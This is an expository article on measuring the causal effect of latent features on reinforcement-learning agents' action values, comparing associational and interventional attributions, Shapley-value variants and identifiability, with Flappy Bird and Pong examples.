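# Estimating the Causal Effect of Latent Features on an Agent's Action Values

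## Background: action values, latent features and explanations of agents

In reinforcement learning, the causal effect of a latent feature on an agent's action values is how much those values change when someone alters the feature and holds everything else fixed. An agent is a program that has learned by trial and error to play a game or control a machine. Its action values are its estimates of the long-run reward from each available action. A latent feature is a quantity that is not given directly in the raw input but that a model can infer from it, such as the distance between two objects in a picture. Researchers estimate these effects because most modern agents are neural networks, and people can learn very little from a network's weights about why the agent prefers one action to another.

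### How an agent scores its actions

Flappy Bird is a simple computer game and a common test case. The player has to steer a bird through the gap between each pair of pillars. The two actions are "up", which flaps the bird's wings, and "down", which lets it fall. An agent that plays from the screen takes in pixels and chooses one of these actions at every time step.

The *state* is the information the agent has for choosing an action at a given moment. In a video game, this is usually the last few frames, because a single frame does not show motion, such as how fast the bird in Flappy Bird is falling. The *reward* is a number the game returns after each action. One version of Flappy Bird gives 0.1 for an ordinary time step, 1 for passing a pair of pillars and −1 for a crash, which also ends the game. The *policy* is the agent's rule for mapping a state to an action, or to a probability for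 each action.

A good move may bring a reward only several steps later, so the agent has to count future rewards as well. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard definitions. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from now on, each multiplied by γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, two ordinary steps (reward 0.1 each) followed by a passed pillar (reward 1) give a return of 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.81 = 1.0. If the third step is a crash (reward −1) instead, the return is 0.1 + 0.09 − 0.81 = −0.62.

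Three quantities follow from the return:

- The *action value* Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards.
- The *state value* V(s) is the average of the action values in that state, weighted by how likely the policy is to pick each action.
- The *advantage* is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). It shows how much better an action is than what the agent would usually do there.

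Many agents take the action with the highest value. For these agents, V(s) equals the largest Q-value, so the chosen action has an advantage of zero and every other action has an advantage of zero or less.

The deep Q-network (DQN) is an agent of this kind. It is a neural network that takes the screen as input and outputs one Q for each action. Training moves Q(s, a) towards the reward the agent has just received plus γ times the highest Q in the next state. The outputs are therefore estimates and can be wrong. An explanation of the agent has to account for these estimates, including their errors, so a correct explanation of the agent may be wrong about Flappy Bird.

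### A change in value is not a change in choice

Suppose that in some frame Q("up") is 5.0 and Q("down") is 4.8, so the agent goes up. The table shows how each output changes when the two values change. The last column gives the probability of "up" under a softmax, a common rule for turning scores into probabilities.

| Change | Q("up"), Q("down") | Advantages | Choice | Probability of "up" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
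| None | 5.0, 4.8 | 0, −0.2 | up | 0.55 |
| Both fall by 2 | 3.0, 2.8 | 0, −0.2 | up | 0.55 |
| Only "up" falls by 0.1 | 4.9, 4.8 | 0, −0.1 | up | 0.52 |
| Only "up" falls by 0.3 | 4.7, 4.8 | −0.1, 0 | down | 0.48 |

A drop of 2 in both values doesn't change what the agent does, but a drop of 0.3 in only one of them does. A narrow gap further along the course might cause the larger drop, since it worsens the bird's prospects whatever the bird does now. Ranking features by their effect on Q("up") alone would put the cause of the larger drop far above the cause of the smaller one, so the ranking wouldn't help explain why the bird went down.

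Wang and colleagues saw the same split in a trained agent. Their network computes V and the advantages in separate streams. Using the driving game Enduro, they marked the pixels each stream was most sensitive to. The value stream responded to the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and to the score display. The advantage stream responded to very little until a car was directly in front, when steering matters.

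The size of an advantage depends on the baseline. In practice, Wang and colleagues subtracted the mean over all actions, which for the first row of the table would give +0.1 and −0.1 instead of 0 and −0.2, without changing the ranking of the actions. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Tree Interpretation from Object Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a decision tree to the advantages of a Flappy Bird agent, and one of its rules gives "down" an advantage of 0.23. Advantages cannot be positive if V is the largest Q, so they must have used a different baseline. Comparing advantages across studies therefore requires checking the baselines first.

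Instead of Q or the advantage, other studies record the action scores or probabilities, count how often the chosen action changes, or let the agent play on and record the reward it earns or the games it wins. Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, measured both move changes and win rate for an agent that plays Go on a 7×7 board and sorts every position into one of 64 groups before it moves. Assigning a position to a different group changed the move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. Pravetz then replaced the agent's moves with random legal ones, one group at a time. This lowered the win rate by only 9.4 percentage points for the group the agent used most, which came up in 33.0% of positions, but by 48.2 points for another group, which came up in 15.4%.

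So a feature can change many moves but few results. Win rate also depends heavily on the opponent. In the same experiments, a policy that gave one fixed response regardless of the board still won 97.2% of its games against the Go program GnuGo, so a win rate in that setting is not a good measure of how closely an agent follows the board. *Escaping Local Views* (2026), which studies teams of cooperating agents, reports that switching off one learned concept at a time lowered the win rate from 1.00 to between 0.00 and 0.90, with ten episodes per setting. None of these figures can be converted into a change in Q.

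### Latent features and where they come from

A colour frame of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, but the next move in Flappy Bird depends on only a few features: the bird's height and speed, the distance to the next pillar, and the position of the gap. These features are latent because no single pixel contains any of them. Researchers obtain such features from three sources.

**A separate model of the input.** An *encoder* is a network that compresses a frame into a short list of numbers, and a *decoder* is a network that rebuilds the frame from that list. The two are trained together to make the rebuilt frame resemble the original, so the list tends to record whatever varies from frame to frame. Liu and colleagues trained such a model on Flappy Bird, with separate lists for the background, the pillars and the bird. To find out what a number represented, they varied it from its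 lowest to its highest value and looked at how the decoder's pictures changed. One of the bird's numbers controlled the vertical distance between the bird and a pillar. The agent receives only pixels, not this number, so the model doesn't show whether the agent computes anything similar.

**A concept layer built into the agent.** *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a concept predictor turns the state into a set of yes-or-no answers and the policy receives only those answers. A user can correct an answer and watch the action change. Pravetz's Go agent uses a version without human labels, with 64 groups that he obtained by clustering the outputs of the agent's encoder. This design guarantees that the feature lies on the path to the action, but the explanation applies to the agent with the added layer, which may play worse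 than the original. The layer did no measurable harm in Go, but the same procedure on the Atari game Breakout produced agents that played at random level.

**A direction in the agent's activations.** Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. Sometimes a single neuron tracks something recognisable. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025) examined a DQN trained to land a spacecraft and found a neuron that was active almost exactly when both landing legs touched the ground. (The overlap between the two sets of states was 0.984, where 1 is a perfect match.) Often the match is less close. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that a network represents far more quantities than a layer has neurons, so each neuron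 mixes several quantities and each quantity spreads over several neurons. It is therefore natural to look for a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons.

Researchers commonly use two tools to find a latent feature. The first, a *linear probe*, is a weighted sum of activations that a researcher fits to predict a known quantity. Training it requires the true values of that quantity, which a game can often supply. For example, the Flappy Bird environment in *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) provides the bird's rotation, vertical velocity and position, although the agent sees only distance readings to nearby obstacles.

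A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is trained without labels. Its encoder turns the activations x into a much longer vector z, whose entries are almost all zero, and its decoder reconstructs the activations as x̂. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀, the reconstruction error plus a penalty of λ for each nonzero entry of z. Each entry of z has its own direction in activation space. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes whose labels are not yet known, and warns that the SAE may miss some features.

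Someone still has to work out what the entries mean. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for a game-playing agent by checking how often a human-defined concept, such as the shape the agent has selected, holds when an entry is on.

Neither tool shows whether the agent uses a detected feature. A probe can read the bird's velocity from a layer even if no later layer uses it. To find out, a researcher has to change the feature while the network runs and check whether the output changes.

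### From saliency maps to features

The older standard explanation is the *saliency map*, an overlay on the input image that is brightest where the pixels matter most for an output. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) distinguishes three ways of making one. Gradient methods calculate how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Modified propagation methods trace relevance back through the network layer by layer. Perturbation methods alter one region of the image at a time and measure how much the output changes.

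In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) introduced a widely used perturbation method for agents. It blurs a small patch of the current frame, runs the agent on the blurred frame, and takes half the squared difference between the old and new action scores as the importance of that patch. Repeating this across the frame gives a map of importance, and a second map uses the change in the value estimate V instead. Their map for a strong Pong agent showed that, just before its winning shot, the agent depended on the position of its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. They took this as a sign that it had memorised a routine against one predictable opponent.

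Maps like these also depend on which output they explain. Greydanus and colleagues found that the regions important for the action scores were generally very different from those important for V. Huber and colleagues compared five perturbation methods on four Atari games and found that the best method for Q was not the best for the advantage. The squared difference also discards the sign, so the map cannot show whether blurring the pillar made "up" look better or worse.

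Researchers also moved from pixels to features because a pixel has no fixed meaning. In Flappy Bird, the same pixel may show the bird in one frame and sky in the next. *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (2018) ranked the game's pixels by their influence on Q, and the top ones lay at the upper left, where the bird tends to be. This shows, unsurprisingly, that the bird's location matters, but not which locations favour which action.

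Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) raise a deeper objection in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. Blurring or masking pixels produces images that would never appear in the game, so the network's response to them may mean little. It also may not change any feature a person would name, since a blurred bird, for example, is still at the same height.

Limited evidence suggests that people find latent features easier to interpret than saliency maps or trees built on pixels. Liu and colleagues interviewed twelve reinforcement-learning practitioners about Flappy Bird. After seeing the decoder's pictures, all twelve correctly identified what the latent variables stood for, whereas seven could say what a saliency map had captured and four could do so for a tree built on pixels. The study covered one game and a small group, and an explanation that is easy to read may still describe the agent inaccurately.

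Naming a feature lets us ask a more exact question than we can answer with a map. Suppose the bird is just below the upper pillar and the agent scores "down" above "up". Recorded games may show that "down" scores well whenever the distance between the bird and the pillar is short, but in ordinary play this distance varies along with the bird's speed, so either could be responsible. We need to find out how the two action values would change if only the distance changed.

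## How a causal attribution differs from an associational one

An associational attribution is calculated from how a feature and an action value vary together in recorded play. A causal attribution is the change in the action value when someone sets the feature to a different value. The two often differ because the features of a game rarely vary one at a time.

In Flappy Bird, a flap moves the bird closer to the upper pillar and gives it upward speed. Suppose an agent responds only to the speed and scores "up" low whenever the bird is rising fast. Low scores for "up" will then coincide with short distances to the upper pillar in the recordings, even though the agent ignores the distance. The recent flap is a *confounder*, a third variable that influences both the feature and the output and so makes them vary together.

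### Setting a feature and observing it

Judea Pearl's notation do(Z = v) means setting the variable Z to the value v, regardless of what would normally determine it. Selecting the recorded frames in which the distance happens to be 5 pixels gives an unusually large share of fast-rising birds, whereas setting the distance to 5 pixels in every frame leaves each bird's speed unchanged.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, write this difference as a formula. They take an output Y that depends on three inputs X₁, X₂ and X₃, which vary together because of a hidden common cause. The expected output after someone sets X₁ is

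E[Y | do(X₁ = x₁)] = Σ E[Y | x₁, x₂, x₃] · p(x₂, x₃),

where the sum runs over all values of X₂ and X₃. (For continuous inputs it becomes an integral.) The expected output when X₁ merely happens to equal x₁ has the same form, with p(x₂, x₃ | x₁) in place of p(x₂, x₃). Setting X₁ therefore breaks its link with the other two inputs but leaves the link between X₂ and X₃ intact.

For an agent, the output is an action value. The average effect on action a of changing a feature z from v to v′ is

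mean over states s of [ Q(s with z set to v′, a) − Q(s with z set to v, a) ].

The choice of states is part of this definition. Suppose that shortening the distance to the upper pillar by 5 pixels raises Q("down") by 0.4 when the bird is near the pillars and has no effect when it is far away. If the bird is near the pillars in a tenth of the recorded frames, the average effect is 0.04 over all frames and 0.4 over the near ones. Both figures are correct, but neither is very informative without a description of the states it averages over.

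The definition of the effect also includes the two values being compared, v and v′. Changing the distance from 10 pixels to 5 may alter the scores a great deal, while changing it from 60 to 55 may do nothing, so "the effect of distance" is incomplete without those values. An average can also hide an effect. If a change raises Q("down") by 0.3 in half of the states and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half, the mean effect is zero even though the agent uses the feature in every state. Reporting the spread of the effects along with their mean is safer.

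### The Causal Concept Effect

The same idea appeared earlier for image classifiers. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, wanted to know whether a concept such as "there is a car in the picture" changes a classifier's output. They describe the origin of an image I with two equations:

(C₀, …, Cₖ) = h(ε₁) and I = g(C₀, …, Cₖ, ε₂).

The C's are concepts, each present (1) or absent (0), and the ε's are random noise. The function h produces the concepts, usually in correlated combinations, and g turns them into pixels. To intervene on C₀, one overrides the value that h produced and leaves everything else alone. The *Causal Concept Effect* of C₀ on a classifier f is then

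CaCE(C₀, f) = E[f(I) | do(C₀ = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C₀ = 0)].

Replacing the classifier's output with Q(s, a) and the image with a state gives the effect defined above, with 0 and 1 as v and v′. Goyal and colleagues also define the effect for concepts with more than two values, where the user has to choose which two values to compare.

In their simplest experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in images of a single red or green bar. In one dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars and only 10% of the vertical bars were red. The trained network still ignored colour, which they verified by recolouring each test bar and comparing the outputs. The CaCE of colour was therefore zero. TCAV, an established method for scoring concepts that relies on correlations, gave colour a score of 1.0 on the same network. When they balanced the colours across the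 two classes, TCAV also gave zero, even though the network's use of colour had not changed.

The definition assumes that someone can change one concept without changing the others. Goyal and colleagues point out that this can fail, for instance when two concepts exclude each other. The effect also depends on g, the process that generates the images. The researchers control that process completely for images of coloured bars, but they have to approximate it with a generative model for photographs.

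### Three numbers for one Pong agent

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. Let b be the height of the ball and e the height of the opponent's paddle, both standardised to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The opponent follows the ball, so the two heights have a correlation of 0.9. Now suppose that a trained agent scores "up" as

Q("up") = 2e.

This agent ignores the ball completely. There are at least three ways to measure how much the ball matters to it.

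| Procedure | Change in Q("up") per unit of b | What the number describes |
|---|---|---|
| Regress recorded Q("up") on b alone | 1.8 | How much higher the score is in frames where the ball is one unit higher |
| Set b in the agent's input and keep e fixed | 0 | How much the agent itself uses the ball's height |
| Move the ball in the game and let the opponent follow | 1.8 | How much the score changes once the game has reacted to the ball |

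The regression slope is the covariance of Q("up") and b divided by the variance of b, which is 2 × 0.9 / 1 = 1.8. This slope accurately summarizes the recordings, but it would be wrong to infer from it that the agent responds to the ball.

The zero in the second row is the effect defined above. The third row also shows a causal effect, but it is the ball's effect on the agent *through the game*. When the ball moves up by one unit, the opponent's paddle moves up by 0.9 on average, and the agent responds to the paddle with 2 × 0.9 = 1.8.

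The first and third numbers agree only because the ball moves the opponent's paddle in this game and nothing else links the two. If a hidden script moved both the ball and the paddle instead, with the same correlation of 0.9, the regression would still give 1.8. But moving the ball by hand would leave the paddle where the script put it, so the third number would drop to 0. The recorded heights would be the same in both cases, so a researcher has to know how the game works to tell which one applies.

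**Regression on both features.** A regression can also recover the zero. If it includes both heights, it looks for coefficients β_b and β_e that make β_b·b + β_e·e as close as possible to 2e. Writing d for 2 − β_e, the mean squared error is

d² + β_b² − 2 × 0.9 × d × β_b.

This is zero only when d and β_b are both zero, so the regression gives β_e = 2 and β_b = 0, which match the agent's true dependence on each input. Recorded data are enough here because they contain every feature the agent uses, the relation is linear, and the ball and paddle sometimes move apart.

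The last condition fails when the correlation is perfect. The 0.9 in the formula becomes 1, the error becomes (d − β_b)², and every pair of coefficients that adds up to 2 fits exactly. Agents with Q("up") = 2e, Q("up") = 2b and Q("up") = e + b would produce identical recordings. High correlations short of 1 are also a problem when there is any noise, such as the part of Q that a linear formula misses, because they multiply the variance of each estimated coefficient by 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. This factor is about 5 at a correlation of 0.9 and about 50 at 0.99.

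Statisticians call the inclusion of other variables *adjustment*. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, use it to explain agents in MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which players gather resources, build units and fight. Their features are counts, such as the number of the opponent's barracks. They fit a sum of many regression trees to replays to predict the change in one count from the current values of all the counts. They then vary one input of the fitted model and hold the others fixed. This gives a causal effect only if the recorded features include every confounder. Zhang and colleagues assume they do, on the grounds that their list contains all the relevant variables. Their results concern how one part of the game affects another while the agent plays, so they are closer to the third number in the table than to the second.

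To estimate the causal effect, a researcher can feed the agent an input with a high ball and a low paddle and read off the action value Q, even if the ball and paddle always moved together in play. This is possible because the agent is a program, whereas researchers studying the economy or the human body can rarely intervene this way.

### The same disagreement in Shapley values

Many attribution methods divide an output among all the features at once, most commonly with *Shapley values*. These come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties together have a majority and none has one alone, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

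The calculation adds the players one at a time and records how much the payoff rises when each player joins. It then averages these rises over all possible orders. If v(S) is the payoff of a group S out of n players, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

summed over all groups S that do not contain i. This is the only rule that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. For example, the shares must add up to the difference between the payoff with all players and the payoff with none, and a player who never changes the payoff must get nothing.

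When explaining an action value, we treat the features as the players, and v(S) is the agent's score when only the features in S are "known". A network needs a complete input, so we have to choose values for the unknown features.

- The *conditional* version averages over recorded states in which the known features have their current values. If the ball is high, the unknown paddle will usually be high too.
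- The *interventional* version fills in the unknown features from randomly chosen recorded states, regardless of the known ones. If the ball is high, the paddle can be anywhere.

Now take the Pong agent in a state where b = e = 1, so that Q("up") = 2. The average score is 0.

| Known features | v, conditional | v, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Ball only | 1.8 | 0 |
| Paddle only | 2 | 2 |
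| Both | 2 | 2 |

In the conditional version, the ball adds 1.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its share of the score of 2 is the average, 0.9. The paddle adds 2 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its share is 1.1. In the interventional version, the ball adds nothing in either order and the paddle adds 2 in both, so the ball's share is 0 and the paddle's is 2.

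The conditional version thus gives almost half of the credit to an object that the agent ignores. Researchers have long disagreed about whether this is an error.

### Which version is right?

Janzing and colleagues argue that it is an error. In their example, two binary features are always equal and the function is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. The second feature has no influence on f, but its conditional Shapley value is 1/4 when both features are 1 and −1/4 when both are 0. Its interventional Shapley value is zero.

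The causal argument distinguishes a feature of the real world from the number entered into the program. The ball's height may influence the paddle's height in the world, but the program takes the two heights as separate inputs, both of which cause its output. Because one input can be changed without changing the other, the unknown inputs should keep their ordinary distribution whatever the known ones are. This is the interventional version, and it requires no knowledge of how the game works.

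The theory behind SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values, used the conditional version. Because that version is hard to calculate, the package approximated it with the interventional version, and other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues considered these improvements a mistake because, in their view, the interventional version was already the right quantity.

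They also ran experiments on linear functions, where they defined the correct attribution of a feature as its coefficient times its distance from the mean. The interventional version calculates exactly this for a linear function, so it came much closer to the correct attribution than the conditional version did. The experiments show that the conditional version calculates something different, but they can't show that it is a worse thing to calculate.

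Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, also start from the do-operator but reach a different conclusion. They object to treating inputs as separate from the world. Their example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington from the season, the weather and the general trend. It predicted 6,117 rentals for a day in October and 6,241 for a day in December, both at about 13 °C. The interventional version of Shapley values gave nearly the same explanation for both days and attributed almost everything to temperature. But 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. The season influences the temperature, and Heskes and colleagues want the explanation to include that influence.

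*Causal Shapley values* let unknown features change in response to known ones, but only along causal links. They split a feature's total effect into a *direct* effect on the output and an *indirect* effect that passes through other features. Interventional Shapley values include only direct effects.

Heskes and colleagues give an example with the same form as the Pong agent, a linear model that uses only the second of two correlated features. If the ball moves the paddle, causal Shapley values match the conditional version, giving the ball 0.9 and the paddle 1.1, and they count the ball's whole share as indirect. If a hidden confounder moves both, setting the ball doesn't move the paddle, so the ball gets 0 and the paddle gets 2, as in the interventional version. A variant of the method counts only orders in which causes come before their effects. When the ball moves the paddle, this variant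 gives the ball 1.8 and the paddle 0.2. Heskes and colleagues think it may suit cases with a clear order in time, but they warn that its values can change abruptly when someone adds a causal link of zero strength.

The conditional version fails on their account too, because it gives 0.9 and 1.1 regardless of the causal structure. Janzing and Heskes therefore agree that correlation alone is the wrong basis. They disagree about whether the intervention happens at the program's input or in the world. The second and third rows of the earlier Pong table show this difference.

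The best-known defence of the conditional version has little to do with causal graphs. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, raise the objection that Atrey and colleagues made to blurred frames: mixing values from different records produces inputs that never occur. (The *data manifold* is the set of inputs that can occur.)

An experiment with artificial data demonstrated the problem. Each record had 20 noisy readings of one hidden value, but in 1% of the records, the first five readings were of the opposite value. A model trained to detect these outliers did so without error. A good explanation of a detected outlier should point to the first five readings. The interventional version failed to rank those five highest in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two-thirds at the highest, because mixing values from different records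 turned ordinary records into outliers. The conditional version did far better.

Frye and colleagues also used census data to train a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The retrained network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people, yet its interventional Shapley value for sex fell to zero. The conditional values hardly changed. In their view, the interventional value hid a remaining bias, since the retrained network could infer sex from the other features.

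If the opponent in Pong tracked the ball perfectly, an agent with Q("up") = 2e and one with Q("up") = 2b would behave identically in every normal game. Conditional Shapley values would describe both agents in the same way, giving each object a credit of 1 at b = e = 1. That is reasonable for someone who cares only about normal games, but someone who wants to know what is inside the agent would not learn whether its action value depends on the opponent or the ball.

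Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose, and they tested a case for each. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the top-ranked features to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking, because the conditional ranking gives some credit to features that the model doesn't use. In the second, they simulated the response of cancer cells to a drug as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise. Here the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because the model used only a few genes from each correlated group. It suited this case better because the researchers wanted to learn about the genes rather than the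 model.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, makes a similar distinction, with the interventional version for debugging and the conditional version for predictive importance. The conditional version also takes more computation. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) explains that it requires estimates of how the unknown features depend on every combination of known ones.

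The effect of a feature on an agent's action values is a fact about the agent, so the interventional version is the natural one here. For the Pong agent, this version gives the paddle a value of 2, which is the effect of moving e from its mean of 0 to its current value of 1. The objection about unrealistic inputs still stands, but it concerns how far one can trust a measured effect, and the conditional version still doesn't measure that effect.

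### Which output the attribution explains

Shapley values for agents raise a further problem, since an agent has more than one output worth explaining. Beechey and colleagues separate three targets in a framework called SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning):

- *Behaviour* is what the agent does. SVERL divides up the change in the probability of an action between knowing all the features and knowing none.
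- *Outcomes* are what the agent achieves, measured by the return it can expect to earn in the game.
- *Predictions* are the agent's own estimates of that return.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the corresponding formulas, which differ only in the quantity that replaces v. Action values such as those of a DQN are predictions, so an attribution for Q does not explain the outcome. Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier work often confused the three, and that no earlier Shapley method explained outcomes.

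Attributing an outcome requires finding the return the agent would earn if it acted without some of its information, which usually means playing the game. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) suggests estimating these returns from repeated play and filling in the unknown features with values consistent with the known ones. Filling them in this way makes the procedure conditional rather than interventional. Separating the three attribution targets doesn't settle the dispute between conditional and interventional approaches, because each target can have a version of either kind.

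A feature can have a large effect on every action value and none on the choice of action, like the narrow gap further along the course in Flappy Bird. *Explain Your Move* (Puri et al., 2019) addresses this with SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), a saliency method that aims to isolate what matters for one action. In chess, it produces a separate map for each of the three best moves in a position. For a latent feature, one can get a similar separation by calculating its effect on the difference between two action values, or on the advantage.

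### A shortcut in real Pong agents

The Pong agent that ignores the ball is hypothetical, but it closely resembles real ones. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) studied neural-network agents that had learned Atari Pong from the screen and achieved high scores. The game's built-in opponent constantly follows the ball, so an agent can position its own paddle by looking at the opponent's. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing, the agent could no longer even catch the ball.

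Importance maps had not revealed the problem because they suggested sensible reasons for the agent's moves as long as the opponent was visible. An associational score would have missed it too, since the agent's actions correlate with the ball's position in normal play.

Hiding a paddle also gives the agent an unfamiliar kind of frame, which might confuse it for other reasons. Delfosse and colleagues avoided this difficulty in a second test environment, where the opponent stays visible but stops moving once it has returned the ball. The objects on the screen are all familiar, and only the link between ball and paddle is broken. In the invented example, this means holding e at 0 while b rises to 1. The regression on b predicts a score of 1.8 for "up", but the agent's actual score is 0. The associational account fails once the conditions differ from those of the recordings, while the coefficients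 of 0 for the ball and 2 for the paddle still predict the score correctly.

The two accounts also lead to different repairs. Someone who believed the agent relied on the ball might try to give it a clearer view of the ball, which would not help. Delfosse and colleagues built agents with a concept layer of relations between objects on the screen, such as distances and speeds, and a person can delete relations from this layer before training. Deleting the distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's forced the agents to use the ball, which corrected the fault. These were new agents trained without that relation, so the result supports the diagnosis but does not measure how strongly the original agents depended on the opponent.

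Their agents learned a policy directly, and the tests measured play rather than action values. The tests therefore don't measure how much Q changes with the opponent's position in a DQN trained on the same game.

### Methods that call their features causal

A method with "causal" in its name does not necessarily estimate an effect in the sense used here. In *Self-Supervised Discovering of Causal Features*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2020) train a second network to produce a mask that dims parts of the frame before the agent sees it. They train the network to let through as little of the frame as possible while keeping the agent's choice of actions nearly unchanged. They call whatever remains visible the causal features.

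A follow-up by Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021), *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extends this to sequences of frames. It draws on *Granger causality*, in which a cause is something that helps to predict a later event. In practice, training again matches the agent's actions, and optionally its state-value estimates, between masked and unmasked frames.

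Both methods run the agent on altered frames, so they provide better evidence than a correlation in the recordings. But they identify which parts of the frame are enough to reproduce the agent's actions. They don't set a feature to another value and measure how the action values change. A mask that leaves the ball visible doesn't show whether a higher ball would raise or lower Q("up"), or by how much.

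A small mask can also leave out something that the agent uses. For example, an agent might go up if either the ball or the opponent's paddle is high. In normal play the two are high together, so a mask that shows only one of them preserves the agent's actions and satisfies both goals. The hidden object then appears irrelevant, although it would determine the action in any frame where the other was low.

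### When an associational account is enough

Forecasting the agent's scores doesn't require an intervention if the game stays the same, because a correlation is enough. In the Pong example, the ball's height alone accounts for 81% of the variance in Q("up") (the square of the 0.9 correlation), so it predicts Q("up") well even though the agent is looking at the paddle.

If the features vary independently, the two kinds of attribution are the same. Chen and colleagues checked this with the function x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, with all three features equal to 1. With independent features, both versions of the Shapley value gave 1, 2 and 3. As the correlations grew, the conditional version divided the credit more evenly among the correlated features. Some environments let a researcher randomise the starting positions of objects, which brings the recordings closer to the independent case.

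An associational score can also reveal that an agent has indirect access to information. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict mortality without giving it the patients' body mass index. The conditional version still assigned importance to the index because it correlates with waist circumference, which the model did use. This would be a mistake in an account of the model's inputs, but it helps an auditor find out whether a forbidden feature can influence decisions through a substitute.

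Correlations can be calculated from existing recordings with little computation, so a researcher with hundreds of candidate features can use them to decide which to test first. This works less well for features that move together closely, such as the ball and the opponent's paddle, because both would rank near the top.

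## When a latent feature has a well-defined effect

The effect of a latent feature depends on which features the model learned. Retraining the same model from a different random start may change what its third feature represents. "The effect of latent feature 3" has a definite value only if the data and the stated assumptions determine what feature 3 is.

### Two sets of features for the same frames

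Suppose the frames of a game depend on two hidden quantities, z₁ and z₂, which are independent standard Gaussians (mean 0, standard deviation 1). An agent scores one of its actions as Q = z₁. Raising z₁ by 1 raises Q by 1, and changing z₂ has no effect on Q.

Now rotate both features by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

The new features are also independent standard Gaussians. A decoder that first undoes the rotation draws exactly the same frames from them, so a model with u₁ and u₂ explains the recordings as well as one with z₁ and z₂. But z₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2, and therefore

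Q = 0.71u₁ + 0.71u₂.

The second feature had no effect before the rotation and now has an effect of 0.71. Both figures are correct because they describe different interventions. Raising u₂ by one unit while holding u₁ fixed raises z₁ and z₂ by 0.71 each. A feature's effect can be anything from −1 to 1, depending on the angle of rotation, which cannot be detected from the frames.

The rotated features can be at least as natural as the original ones. For example, if z₁ is the bird's height in Flappy Bird and z₂ is the gap's height, u₁ is proportional to the vertical distance between them, which is what a player watches.

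A model is *identifiable* if only one setting of it fits the distribution of the data. Few models meet this standard exactly, so theorems usually allow some ambiguity. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) lists three common kinds of ambiguity, which have different consequences for the effect on Q = z₁.

| Remaining ambiguity | The model might learn | Effect on Q |
|---|---|---|
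| Order and scale | 2z₁ | 0.5 per unit instead of 1 |
| A separate curve for each feature | z₁³ | Different per unit at different points |
| Linear mixing | (z₁ − z₂)/√2 | 0.71 here, other values for other mixtures |

The first two are harmless if the researcher reports the change in Q between two described situations, such as the bird level with the gap and the bird well above it, instead of the change per unit. Linear mixing remains a problem because it alters what the researcher changes.

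### Why frames alone are not enough

The rotation is a special case of a theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018). In a *disentangled* representation, changing a single true factor changes a single learned feature. The theorem shows that, for two or more independent factors z, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z and every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z. A model built on f(z) therefore produces the same frames as the true one. A method given only the frames can't distinguish the two models, so its features must be entangled with respect to at least one of them.

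The result holds for uniform distributions as well as Gaussian ones, because one can convert each uniform variable to a Gaussian, rotate, and convert back. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that more data would not help.

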